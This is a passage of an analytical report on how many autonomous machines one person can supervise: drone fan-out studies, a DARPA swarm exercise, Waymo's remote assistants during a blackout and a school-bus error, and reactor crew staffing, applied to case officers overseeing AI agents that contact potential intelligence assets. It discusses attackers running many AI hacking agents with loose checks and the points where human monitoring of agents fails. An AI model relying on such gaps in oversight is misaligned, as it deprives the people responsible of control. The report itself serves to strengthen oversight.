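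The agents are also becoming more capable. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two AI models recently solved the hardest hacking test the UK's AI Security Institute has built, a result the NCSC described on 1 December as "a significant step up in cyber capability". When agents need less help, one attacker can run more of them, even without getting better at supervising them.

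### Why an attacker can run a wider span

How many agents a person can supervise depends on how long each check takes, which depends on how serious an error would be and who would bear the consequences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ten-minute check of a target misses a serious error one time in ten, while an hour-long review misses one time in a hundred. In an eight-hour day, a supervisor doing quick checks covers 48 targets and misses about five serious errors. With the longer reviews, the same supervisor covers eight targets a day and misses one serious error every two or three working weeks.

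The quick look is better for an attacker. The five errors waste some computing time and perhaps lose the attacker a few stolen accounts, and the other 43 targets are worth far more than the careful supervisor's eight. For a case officer, the five errors could put five people in danger of prison. The officer also has to answer for those errors to a senior officer, an inspector or a court, and the 43 successes would be a weak defence.

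The attacker also saves the time needed to be able to explain decisions later. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* summarises Five Eyes advice to organisations that use AI agents. According to that advice, problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review, and the range of tools and behaviours available to an agent makes a given course of action harder to explain. A hacker can accept both difficulties, but a service that must show why it approached a particular person can't, so its officers have to spend part of their day understanding decisions that turned out fine.

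The contrast is weaker for hackers who work for a state. Their superiors may care a great deal about a diplomatic row or a lost source of access, and a group that gets caught can lose months of work. But these are harms to the attacker's own side. The companies and employees whose data is stolen have no say in how carefully the operators check the agents' work.

The attackers' numbers are therefore a bad guide for an intelligence service. The attackers could pursue thirty or fifty targets because they accepted many failures and left most of the consequences to strangers. A service that copied their ratio would have to tolerate failure as they did, at least wherever its AI agents deal with people. It could more safely copy some of their routine work, where someone can refile a document that an agent misfiles. The Chinese-speaking group, for example, kept 13 agents running on a schedule to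 collect material from websites, including public military documents and contract notices.

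## Drone operators: experiments on how many machines one person can manage

The hackers in Anthropic's cases found out by trying how many targets they could cover. Engineers who work on robots and drones prefer to calculate in advance how many machines one person can manage, because an army or a delivery company has to decide how many operators to hire, and an unattended drone may crash. They have had a formula since 2003 and a correction to it since 2008. They have also run experiments, though most used simulators and had few participants.

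### Deriving fan-out

*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) proposed a measure called fan-out, an estimate of how many robots one person can effectively operate at once. Its example is a very simple robot that drives in a given compass direction until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. A person who points it across an open field can do something else while it drives. The robot's neglect time (NT) is how long it can be left alone before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum, and the interaction time (IT) is how long the person needs to get it going again.

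Suppose the robot drives alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention. The formula takes three steps:

1. A full cycle lasts NT + IT, which is ten minutes.
2. The robot takes up IT/(NT + IT) of the person's time, which is a tenth.
3. The person runs out of time when these shares add up to one, so the largest possible number of robots is the share turned upside down, (NT + IT)/IT.

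This simplifies to:

FO = NT/IT + 1

In the example, fan-out is ten. While one robot drives alone for nine minutes, the person can spend one minute on each of nine others. The "+ 1" counts the first robot.

According to the formula, an engineer can raise fan-out by making robots that run longer alone or take less time to help. But improving one can worsen the other. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic, which might run alone for much longer, but writing the instructions could use up all the time saved. They also point out that just slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time. Similarly, an AI agent that sends one message a day would need help less often than one that sends ten, without being any better at conversation.

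Interaction time includes choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and expressing the plan in a form it accepts. Olsen and Goodrich thought that understanding the situation was probably the biggest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots became. Choosing a robot gets harder as the number of robots grows, so interaction time rises with fan-out, although the formula treats it as fixed.

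Software can make the choice instead, but only as well as it can recognise what needs attention. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a security system that shows the guard whichever camera has picked up the most movement. In a windstorm, that system would show the guard moving trees. The alerts on SCSP's console could fail in the same way.

### Adding the time machines spend waiting

The 2003 formula assumes that each machine gets help the moment it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time it spends waiting (WT):

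FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

People can solve only one complex problem at a time, so if two drones need help at once, one waits until the operator has finished with the other. A drone may also wait because the operator hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. Cummings and Mitchell call this a loss of situation awareness and say it can last from seconds to minutes.

The formula adds waiting time to interaction time, even though a waiting machine takes up none of the operator's attention, because the machine isn't performing acceptably during either. It can be rewritten as (NT + IT + WT)/(IT + WT), which is the whole cycle divided by the time the machine spends waiting or getting help. The result is the number of machines at which, on average, one is waiting or getting help at any moment. This is a stricter standard than whether the operator has any time left. Cummings and Mitchell meant the formula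 as an upper limit and warned against using it to predict exactly how many vehicles a person could control.

### Twelve people with four drones each

Estimates from earlier simulator studies of how many drones one person could control ranged from one to 12. To find out how much waiting mattered, Cummings and Mitchell asked 12 people to supervise four simulated drones attacking enemy air defences. Most were officers or trainee officers, and nine had flown aircraft, but none had operated drones in service. The drones flew themselves, but the operator had to change their plans when something unexpected happened, make sure they reached the right targets on time and, in most versions, command them to arm and fire. After at least 90 minutes of training, each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a new plan and a harder one with 13.

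Three people used each of four versions of the software. The "manual" version listed the drones' schedules in a table of text, and the "passive" version drew the same information as coloured timelines. The "active" version also highlighted moments when several drones would need the operator at once, and suggested how to spread the work. The "superactive" version armed and fired by itself when the simulated rules allowed it, unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. The operator was on the loop for those actions but still had to replan routes.

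| Source of delay | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Operator working on the drone's problem | 81.5 seconds | 57.6 seconds |
| Drone waiting in a queue | 35.0 seconds | 43.4 seconds |
| Operator had not noticed the problem | **263.7 seconds** | 239.7 seconds |

Drones lost far more time to problems that operators hadn't noticed than to waiting in a queue for a busy operator. Cummings and Mitchell counted a delay as unnoticed only when a drone needed attention and the operator was not doing any other task, so in principle the operator had time to help. Some operators forgot to fire at a target and left the drone circling, and others let a drone fly into a dangerous area without trying to redirect it. Unnoticed problems made up 63% of all delay in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones.

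The software could record mouse clicks but not thoughts, so operators may have spent some of this time silently working out what to do. This is unlikely to explain most of the more than sevenfold gap between unnoticed problems and queues.

Cummings and Mitchell then put the measured delays from the harder sessions into both formulas. Including waits lowered the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the version of the software. For example, a prediction of ten drones under the 2003 formula would fall to between about three and six. The smallest drop came with the superactive version, in which the operator only had to veto arming and firing, but unnoticed problems still lowered the predicted capacity by 36%.

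Users of the active version, which gave the most advice, unexpectedly had longer queues in the harder sessions than people who had only the timelines. When they had nothing else to do, they fixated on removing the future bottlenecks that the software highlighted, kept asking to move deadlines and lost track of what the drones were doing. A console that suggests improvements to a case officer's schedule all day might have the same effect, because the officer would always have another suggestion to deal with.

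The percentages are not very reliable. Each version had only three people, so one unusually forgetful person could change a result, and the differences between versions in unnoticed delay were not statistically significant overall. The simulator also ran several times faster than real time, so the delays in seconds can't be assumed to apply to other jobs. Every operator had four drones throughout, so the lower capacities were calculated rather than observed. Olsen and Goodrich had suggested testing capacity directly by adding robots until the results stop improving. The ranking of the delays is more convincing than their size, because unnoticed problems were the largest source of delay in both the easier and the harder sessions.

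Both formulas also assume the operator works without a pause. Cummings and Mitchell cite several earlier studies in which people performed significantly worse once their utilisation, the share of time they spent on tasks, passed 70%. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo's simulation of teams in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* similarly suggests that operators may do better below their maximum capacity. A manager who wants to leave this margin would therefore plan for about 70% of the number that the 2003 formula gives. Cummings and Mitchell also note that people lose situation awareness through boredom as well as overload.

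### How long a machine can run, and how long the operator thinks it can

In practice, neglect time depends on the person as well as the machine. Olsen and Goodrich noticed that users who didn't trust a robot stepped in much sooner. Sometimes they were right to, because they could see the robot heading into a dead end before it detected a problem.

*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson, Goodrich and colleagues, 2025) splits neglect time into how long the robot can manage by itself and how long the person estimates that it can. The robot's real ability sets the upper limit on fan-out. The further the person's estimate is from that ability, the further the achieved fan-out falls below the limit. In the paper's study, this model predicted fan-out better than the two most common older models, which both overestimated it.

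Perkins's doctoral dissertation, *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), reports the same advantage across three experiments. Perkins concludes that how many machines a person can run depends on how well the person's habits of attention match the machines' ability, not only on the machines' autonomy. If so, an agency that gives its officers a better AI agent may see no gain until they learn how long they can leave it unattended. That could take a while if the agency replaces the underlying model every few months.

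### A worked example for a case officer

Nobody has published neglect times for AI agents that write to potential assets, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a conversation can run for 240 minutes before the officer has to step in, and each intervention takes ten minutes. The 2003 formula gives a fan-out of 240/10 + 1, or 25. If each conversation also waits 20 minutes for help, the corrected formula gives 240/30 + 1, or nine.

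| Assumption | Conversations per officer | Officers needed for 300 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No waiting, officer always busy | 25 | 12 |
| No waiting, officer busy at most 70% of the time | 17 | 18 |
| 20 minutes of waiting per need | 9 | 34 |

An officer with nine conversations spends only 90 minutes of each 270-minute cycle helping them, a third of the time, and so will look underused to the manager. Assigning more conversations would be a mistake if the 20 minutes of waiting happen because the officer doesn't notice problems, since the officer would then have more to overlook. If the waiting has another cause, such as a slow alert system, the agency could fix the alerts and then safely assign more conversations.

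With 300 conversations, one officer has 50 seconds for each in a 250-minute cycle. The needs themselves would take 50 hours.

The number of conversations an officer takes on also depends on how long the officer trusts each one to run unattended. An officer who trusts each conversation for only 110 minutes, and spends ten minutes on each check, can cover 12 instead of 25. An officer who trusts each one for 350 minutes can nominally cover 36, because a 360-minute cycle has room for 36 ten-minute checks. But each conversation then spends 110 minutes of the cycle in trouble. At any moment, about 24 are running acceptably, the officer is helping one, and 11 are in trouble and waiting for help. Exceeding the upper limit of 25 by 11 therefore adds only to the number waiting.

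These numbers may be too pessimistic for SCSP's plan, because a stranger may take a day or two to answer a message and very little can go wrong while nobody is writing. If a conversation takes ten minutes of an officer's time whenever it needs attention, one officer could handle 300 conversations only if each ran for about 50 working hours, or just over six eight-hour days, before needing attention again. That might be plausible for an early, slow exchange about someone's research, but it becomes much less plausible as the conversation gets closer to recruitment.

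The harder problem is measuring neglect time. Olsen and Goodrich's robot visibly stops when it hits a tree, and Cummings and Mitchell knew when each drone needed help because they wrote the unexpected events into the simulation. But a conversation in which the AI has begun to frighten the other person can look normal for days. An agency could estimate neglect time by having its AI agents write to role-players, then asking experienced officers to mark where in the transcripts they would have stepped in. If the officers disagreed widely, there would be no single neglect time to put into the formula.

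### One commander with a hundred robots

All these calculations give a few dozen machines at most, but in November 2021 one person supervised far more. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) answers "Yes!", using evidence from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Teams sent small drones and wheeled rovers through mock towns at army training sites, where printed tags represented hostile fighters, explosives and intelligence.

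The commander wore a virtual reality headset and couldn't see the real vehicles. To search a building, the commander selected it and a tactic called "surveil", and software chose and sent suitable vehicles from nearby. The vehicles planned their own routes, and drones flew back when their batteries ran low. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback, who selects a play and makes small adjustments. The team also prepared mission plans in advance, so a single signal could launch dozens of vehicles.

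The figure of 100 vehicles for one commander includes simulated ones. On the main days of the final exercise, the team had between 81 and 93 physical vehicles and at least 30 simulated ones, which the commander controlled in the same way. On 16 November the commander used 74 different physical vehicles in the first 35 minutes, and simulated ones brought the total to 103 different vehicles. The next day the commander had more than 100 vehicles on tasks at once, but all of them were simulated. On the last day the team put out 140 physical vehicles, the most of any shift, but two commanders shared them.

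To estimate workload, the researchers fitted the commanders with a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded speech. A meter on the table measured noise. Neural networks turned the readings into a score out of 100 every five seconds, and 60 or more counted as overload. The commanders were overloaded in 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, or about 3%. They crossed the threshold often, in eight of the 12 recorded shifts, but usually came back below it quickly. The longest overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. Adams and colleagues report that the commanders completed their missions, often in difficult conditions.

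The 3% figure is less precise than it looks. An eye tracker would not fit with the headset, so the researchers used an average value for visual workload, even though the job is largely visual. The noise meter kept failing. The networks had been trained on data from people who supervised a single simulated aircraft, and stress seems to have inflated the scores for physical effort. Still, the pattern is more believable than the exact percentage, because the scores rose and fell with what the commanders were doing.

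Overload seems to have depended more on problems during the mission than on the number of vehicles. The longest overload came with only about 30 simulated vehicles in play, when the mobile network had failed and the commander was struggling to get commands through. Interaction time also depends partly on the operator's patience. On 16 November, when senior visitors were watching, the commander stepped in early to get the swarm moving, though he or she would normally have left blocked vehicles to clear on their own. More than half of that day's overload came in the first 35 minutes.

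### Why commanding groups raises the number

A command to a group takes roughly as long as a command to one machine, so the interaction time per machine falls as the group grows. If each ten-minute instruction from the invented case officer in the earlier example covers 12 conversations, 25 such groups would cover 300 conversations, which matches the "hundreds" in SCSP's plan. The officer might tell every AI agent in a group to stop discussing travel, for example, or to wait two days before answering anyone who asks for money.

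This works only if the 12 conversations need the same thing at the same time. If each of the 12 people raises a different problem every four hours, the group needs the officer about every 20 minutes, and grouping has saved nothing. The OFFSET commanders had the same problem when they could not trust the software to pick the vehicles. They had to select them one at a time, and one commander said this left them "stuck in the mud" and unable to think about anything at a higher level. Once, the commander had to select only simulated drones, knowing that launching a real one by mistake could endanger the safety crew.

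Perkins's dissertation finds that group commands are necessary for very large numbers of agents but have a measurable drawback, because the operator sees less of each agent and has less control over it. A drone swarm can tolerate this drawback. The OFFSET vehicles cost between about $750 and $3,900 each, and if one breaks down, another can search the building. Potential assets can't replace one another in this way, and an officer who directs dozens of conversations as a group may not learn that one of the people has become frightened.

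### What the OFFSET workload scores leave out

The OFFSET study measured the commanders' workload but not how many failing vehicles they overlooked. A problem that a commander hasn't noticed adds nothing to their workload, so a low score could mean that the swarm was running well or that the commander had lost track of it. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the largest delays occurred while the operators were doing nothing, and sensors like those used in OFFSET might have recorded that time as comfortable.

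Commanders in the study sometimes lost track of their vehicles. On 16 November the commander spent three minutes and 35 seconds in overload while trying to work out how many vehicles were still active and how many drones needed new batteries. On 17 November the team launched in strong winds at 13:31, and one model of drone began falling out of the sky almost immediately. The commander was not receiving the vehicles' positions and did not try to recall that model until 13:37. During another failure, the position data was at least half a minute out of date.

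There were only two commanders, and they also had advantages that an ordinary operator would lack. Both had helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week. Other people changed the batteries, watched for danger in the field and told the commander which tactics to issue. The printed tags made recognition easy, and Adams and colleagues accept that less reliable recognition might increase the workload. The exercise shows that a well-supported expert can direct a very large group of machines towards a goal, but it gives no reason to think that the expert would catch one of them doing something harmful.

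In a follow-up, researchers could make a few vehicles misreport what they had found, without warning the commander, and record how many false reports the commander caught and how long it took. This would show whether commanders catch a smaller share of false reports as the swarm grows, even while their workload stays normal. Before most of these drones were built, psychologists were already running laboratory experiments on why people stop noticing errors in machines they have come to trust.

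### Rules for one operator and many drones

American regulators have so far avoided setting a limit on how many drones one person can control. Under Part 107, the current rules for small commercial drones, a pilot needs a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to control several aircraft at once (Stack, 2026, *UAV/UAS Commercial Operations and Authorizations*). In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a new set of rules for flights beyond the operator's sight, which would make it routine for one person to control several drones.

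The proposal would do without traditional pilots. According to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*, each company would employ an operations supervisor, who oversees overall safety, and flight coordinators, who monitor the flights and need no pilot's certificate. Nilsson's *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (2025) says a company must not assign a coordinator more aircraft than that person can safely manage "under normal and emergency conditions". The proposal also caps some fleets, allowing up to 100 aircraft for a company with a package delivery permit, but this cap applies to the company, which could employ ten coordinators for those aircraft or, if it could show that this was safe, one.

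Leaving out a fixed ratio is sensible given the research, because fan-out depends on the machines, the task and the software, and the OFFSET commanders' workload changed from one minute to the next with the same equipment. A fixed number would be too strict for some companies and too lax for others. The drawback is that the "safely managed" standard depends on how safety is tested. If a company measured how busy its coordinators were, it could conclude that they had time for more aircraft, and it would miss the delays that Cummings and Mitchell found to be the largest.

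Some operators object to a different part of the proposal, under which coordinators would give high-level commands through automated systems instead of flying the aircraft by hand. According to DLA Piper (2025), a law firm that reviewed the public comments, critics argued that this would remove human intervention as a safety backstop and ground companies that rely on skilled pilots. High-level commands shorten interaction time, which lets each coordinator handle more aircraft. But if the automation fails, a coordinator who can act only through it may be unable to help, however quickly they notice the failure.

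Nilsson also notes that the proposal moves responsibility for safety from the individual pilot to the company, which decides how many aircraft each coordinator gets. SCSP's plan for case officers instead places responsibility on an individual Responsible Officer, who might have little say in how many conversations the agency assigns.

The law gives the FAA until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that the rule was still under White House review, where it had been since 10 July. The FAA had already reopened the public comment period once, to ask how drones and crewed aircraft should detect and avoid each other.

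The proposed wording about emergencies would be a useful addition to SCSP's plan. Suppose a newspaper exposes one of the false identities that an officer's AI agents use, and on the same morning 36 people ask who they have really been talking to. If the officer spends ten minutes on each person, the last one waits almost six hours. If an agency set its limit for mornings like this instead of ordinary ones, it would give each officer far fewer than 36 conversations or have other officers ready to step in.

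## Robotaxis: seventy remote assistants for three thousand cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the driverless taxi company, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is roughly 43 cars per person, more than most of the drone research suggests one person can supervise. Waymo can do this mainly because it doesn't ask anyone to watch the cars.

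### How a car asks for help

The most detailed descriptions of this work are in letters that seven companies sent to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. One of them, Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, explains that Aurora's driverless trucks must stay safe even if nobody answers their requests. Waymo's letter describes a cycle that rests on the same principle:

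1. The car meets something ambiguous and sends a question, while its software stays in control of the driving.
2. The system assigns the question to a free assistant who is certified for that type of request.
3. The assistant replies with a fact or a suggestion, such as a path around an obstacle.
4. The car checks a suggested path against what its sensors show at that moment, and can follow, delay or reject it.
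5. The assistant returns to a general pool and takes the next question from whichever car asks.

Waymo says that its assistants respond within seconds on average, and that the car resolves the vast majority of its requests for help by itself before anyone replies. In one of Waymo's examples, an assistant suggested a route, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter that route.

Some tasks take much longer. A specialist team in the United States deals with collisions, police officers and towing. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), after a Waymo car hit a student who was walking in Santa Monica, an assistant called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. An assistant who spends half an hour on a collision could have answered 60 thirty-second questions instead.

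For most of a trip, then, a Waymo car has no human in the loop to approve its ordinary decisions, or on the loop to notice a bad one. Because the car reports its own problems, it only has to wait until an assistant is free. This avoids the largest delay in Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment, which arose when operators overlooked problems they had time to deal with. The weakness is that the car has to detect the problem itself.

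### How many cars each assistant covers

The figure of 43 cars per assistant overstates the workload, because many of the cars are parked, charging or in a depot at any given moment. Waymo's fleet was driving a little over four million miles a week, or about 190 miles per car per day. Assuming the cars average 15 to 20 miles an hour in city traffic, between 1,200 and 1,600 are moving at a typical moment, or 17 to 23 per assistant. The ratio will be higher in busy hours unless Waymo adds staff, and the company says it plans staffing by city, time of day and expected trips. Some of the 70 assistants also belong to the specialist team, so they may be handling a collision when quick questions arrive.

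The fleet had grown to 4,488 cars by November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. With 70 assistants, each would cover 64 cars, but Waymo has probably hired more people, and there seems to be no newer public figure for staff on duty. Waymo also says that software improvements have cut the number of requests per mile. If so, each assistant could cover more cars without working harder, as the fan-out formula predicts for machines that run longer without help.

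Tesla, which has run a driverless service in Austin since June 2025, has published even less. Its letter lists assistance centres in Austin and Palo Alto but doesn't give the number of people who work there. Tesla's operators also take requests from a queue, and connect to a car only when the software assigns them to it. Unlike Waymo's assistants, they may steer a car as a last resort, at up to 10 miles an hour. An operator can't help other cars while driving one remotely, so even occasional remote driving could lower the number of cars each operator can cover.

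Tesla's service is also much smaller. James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, reports that it had passed one million miles without a safety monitor in the car by early September, a distance Waymo's fleet was covering in under two days in February. Waymo asserts in its letter that some Chinese operators use remote driving, but it gives no staffing figures for them that would allow a comparison of ratios.

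### The missing number

Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their cars request human help, and all seven refused to say, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Without that number, outsiders can't work out how busy an assistant is.

Suppose that 1,400 cars are active and that each answer takes 30 seconds. If each car needs one answer an hour, the work would occupy about 12 people full time, and a staff of 70 would be idle for most of the day. If each car needs five answers an hour, the work would occupy 58 people, and the same staff would be busy 83% of the time, above the 70% at which operators in earlier studies began to perform worse. Waymo's public figures are compatible with either case.

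Waymo argues that the raw number of requests "is not material", because the car usually resolves the question alone. That objection is fair, but Markey had also asked what share of requests ended with a person changing the car's plan, which would have addressed it. Waymo withheld that figure too, and treats both numbers and its ratio of assistants to cars as trade secrets. Motional, another of the seven, did disclose that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. The drop could mean that its cars make far fewer requests, or that they make just as many about other things.

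The robotaxi company Zoox says in its letter that it tracks how busy its assistants are in real time. When they have too much to do, it can bring in more staff, move sessions to another centre or make fewer cars available to passengers. This is a more useful control than a fixed ratio of assistants to cars. An agency could similarly stop its AI agents from opening new conversations whenever its officers fell behind. The approach works better when demand rises gradually than when it jumps, because the cars already on the road still need answers.

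The senator's report discusses signal delay at length. The one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for Waymo's American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines, where half of its assistants work. Such delays would matter greatly to someone steering a moving car, but they matter much less when the car has stopped and is waiting for help. The extra tenth of a second to the Philippines is trivial compared with the time the car may spend in a queue.

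### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm before they cross. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and some of the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service, had the cars pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves.

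The most likely cause of the problem is the one Waymo gives, that the questions came close together. The total number was probably manageable. Even if each of the 7,000 crossings had produced a 30-second question, 70 assistants could have answered them all in 50 minutes. Cars that got stuck would have added more questions, though, and Waymo hasn't said how long the answers took or how many of the assistants on duty could give them.

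A simple calculation shows what happens when they do. The rates are invented, because the real ones are secret.

| | Ordinary hour | Surge |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that need an answer | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| Assistants needed, at 30 seconds per answer | 25 | **100** |
| Questions that 70 assistants can answer | 8,400 | 8,400 |
| Growth of the queue per hour | None | **3,600** |

In an ordinary hour, the 70 assistants are busy only 36% of the time. When demand quadruples, they fall behind, and the queue at first grows by one question a second. Working faster hardly helps, because they would have to cut the time per answer from 30 seconds to 21 just to keep up.

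The queue eventually stops growing because a waiting car sends no new questions. With 1,400 active cars, it levels off when about 420 are standing still, because the other 980 then send only as many questions as 70 people can answer. A typical car drives for seven minutes, waits three minutes for an answer, and then does the same again.

Real traffic makes this worse, because a stationary car blocks the one behind it. Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that images from that day show some robotaxis blocking others. Someone may have to free particular cars before others can move, Smith points out, which is hard if the system treats each car's request separately. Before Waymo published its account, Smith suggested that the wireless network might have failed, that the cars might have rejected everything the assistants proposed, or that requests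 might have exceeded what the assistants could handle. Waymo's account supports the last of these. Smith adds that sorting and assigning requests poorly can cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone would.

### Why the average gave no warning

Judged only by averages, the staffing in this example looks very generous, since 50 questions arrive in an ordinary minute and the assistants could answer 140. If the cars run into trouble independently of one another, chance alone will almost never produce more than about 70 questions in a minute. Averaging over a longer record wouldn't help much either, because a fourfold surge lasting four hours once a year would add only 0.14% to the year's questions.

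A blackout across a third of a city can leave many cars needing help at once, and so can a software fault, because the cars all run much the same software. To judge whether 70 assistants are enough, a company has to work out what the worst shared problem would be and how many cars it would affect. An independent audit of Waymo's programme in 2025 examined training, daily operations and whether the work counted as assistance or driving. Waymo doesn't mention any test of how the staff would cope with a surge in requests for help.

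Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of confirmation requests its cars sent to remote assistants. It said these checks dated from its early deployment, when it was being especially cautious, and had worked in smaller outages. It began sending the whole fleet information about regional power failures so that cars could cross junctions with less hesitation when the traffic lights were out. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures, coordinate more with the city and update its training for police and firefighters. In its account, Waymo didn't mention hiring more assistants.

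Reducing the number of questions makes sense because many of the cars in San Francisco were in effect sending the same request. Assistants spent time answering each one separately, when one answer could serve all the cars, much as one command can direct a group of drones. However, a wrong answer would also reach all of them.

The update may not help with the next emergency, which could be an earthquake or a flood. Smith wants companies and regulators to plan for lost communications, overwhelmed assistants and overwhelmed recovery crews together. He also argues that a car shouldn't count as highly automated if it pauses in a live traffic lane, in a way a human driver wouldn't, until someone replies.

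It also matters to case officers what an AI agent does while it waits for a human. An agent writing to a stranger about their research can usually stay silent for a day without harm. But if an asset has just written that the police are at the door, silence could be the worst response, and a surge of questions from other conversations could keep anyone from answering.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

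During the blackout, remote assistants answered too late. A few weeks later in Austin, an assistant gave a car a wrong answer.

Waymo already knew its cars had trouble with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road safety regulator, describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December 2025 and changed the software.

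According to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a school bus stopped to pick up children shortly before eight in the morning on 12 January 2026, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. The car then sent a question to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, and there were no crashes.

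The senator's report uses this case to question the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The criticism is justified. A car can check a suggested path against its sensor data, as in the case of the cyclist. Here, though, the car requested help identifying something because its own reading was uncertain, so it had much less basis for rejecting the answer. Asking a person made the outcome worse, since the car had already stopped and could have stayed where it was.

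The report's questions about whether the assistant had a US driver's licence or saw out-of-date images are less convincing. The assistant was in Michigan, whereas the staff Waymo allows to hold foreign licences are in the Philippines. The car was standing still, so a delay of a fraction of a second is unlikely to explain the assistant's answer. The NTSB hasn't yet established why the assistant said no. It could examine whether time pressure contributed, because Waymo judges its assistants on speed as well as accuracy.

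Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of self-driving cars, notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the December recall had not completely fixed the problem, and expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. In the meantime, a company could require two assistants to agree before a car passes a possible school bus, and have the car stay put if they disagree. This would double the staff time for each of these questions, which is manageable if they are rare. A company that applied the rule to every question would need twice as many assistants or half as many cars.

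### When the car has no question to ask

In April and May 2026, some Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones, which exposed the other weakness of the arrangement. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the cars had failed to recognise the zones or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo changed the software and made more remote assistance possible for cars that had entered such a zone.

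Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes again in the autumn. On 11 November, California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways after three of them had entered a closed construction area near Burlingame. *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company then stopped such rides everywhere. Later that month it issued two recalls, which *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) also covers. The recall documents list 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, with no collisions or injuries.

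More assistants would have shortened the queue in San Francisco, and extra help can get a car out of a construction zone sooner, but more assistants would probably have done little to keep cars from entering closed lanes. A car that doesn't recognise a closure won't request help with it, and Waymo's assistants don't watch for cars that fail to request help. The alerts in SCSP's plan for case officers have the same weakness.

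Despite these problems, Waymo reports that its cars have had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Fortune that such figures are hard to interpret because the software keeps changing. They also cover only crashes, so they leave out the bus in Austin and the closed lanes. Given that record, a city might reasonably accept this arrangement for its taxis. An intelligence service has no comparable record for AI agents, and would struggle to compile one if it never learned about the people the agents harmed.

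California had already tightened its rules in the spring, when the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced standards for the training and qualifications of remote assistants. Companies must also answer calls from police and firefighters within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order. A limit on response time is better than a fixed number of cars per assistant, because a company has to meet it even on its worst day. But the announcement sets no such limit for requests from the cars themselves.

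The announcement also doesn't mention a maximum number of cars per assistant, and the senator's report found no federal standards for remote assistance. A robotaxi company can therefore change its ratio without first showing in a simulated emergency that its staff can cope. The US nuclear regulator, by contrast, has used simulator trials to help decide how few people may run a group of reactors.

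## Reactor control rooms: how a regulator tested a small crew for twelve reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, decided in 2021 that three operators could safely run twelve small reactors from one control room. It relied mostly on the reactors' design and on tests in which crews dealt with simulated accidents. The design, by the American company NuScale Power, was the first for a small modular reactor to go through the NRC's certification review, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC nears completion of NuScale SMR design review* (2020).

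### From twelve operators to three

The NRC wrote its staffing rules with large reactors in mind. They don't cover more than two reactors in one control room, and they require a licensed operator at the controls for each fuelled reactor, which would have meant up to 12 people for NuScale's plant. A footnote to the rules suggests six operators for three reactors that share a control room, according to *NuScale Topical Report* (2021), a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the expert panel that advises the NRC.

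NuScale proposed six operators for twelve reactors in September 2015 and tested crews of that size in August 2016. Those crews did well enough that NuScale tested crews of three in May 2019. The NRC accepted the three-person crew in a safety evaluation dated 26 May 2021, which is reproduced in NuScale Power's *NuScale Control Room Staffing Plan* (2021). The plan gives each operator four reactors, eight times as many as the footnote suggests.

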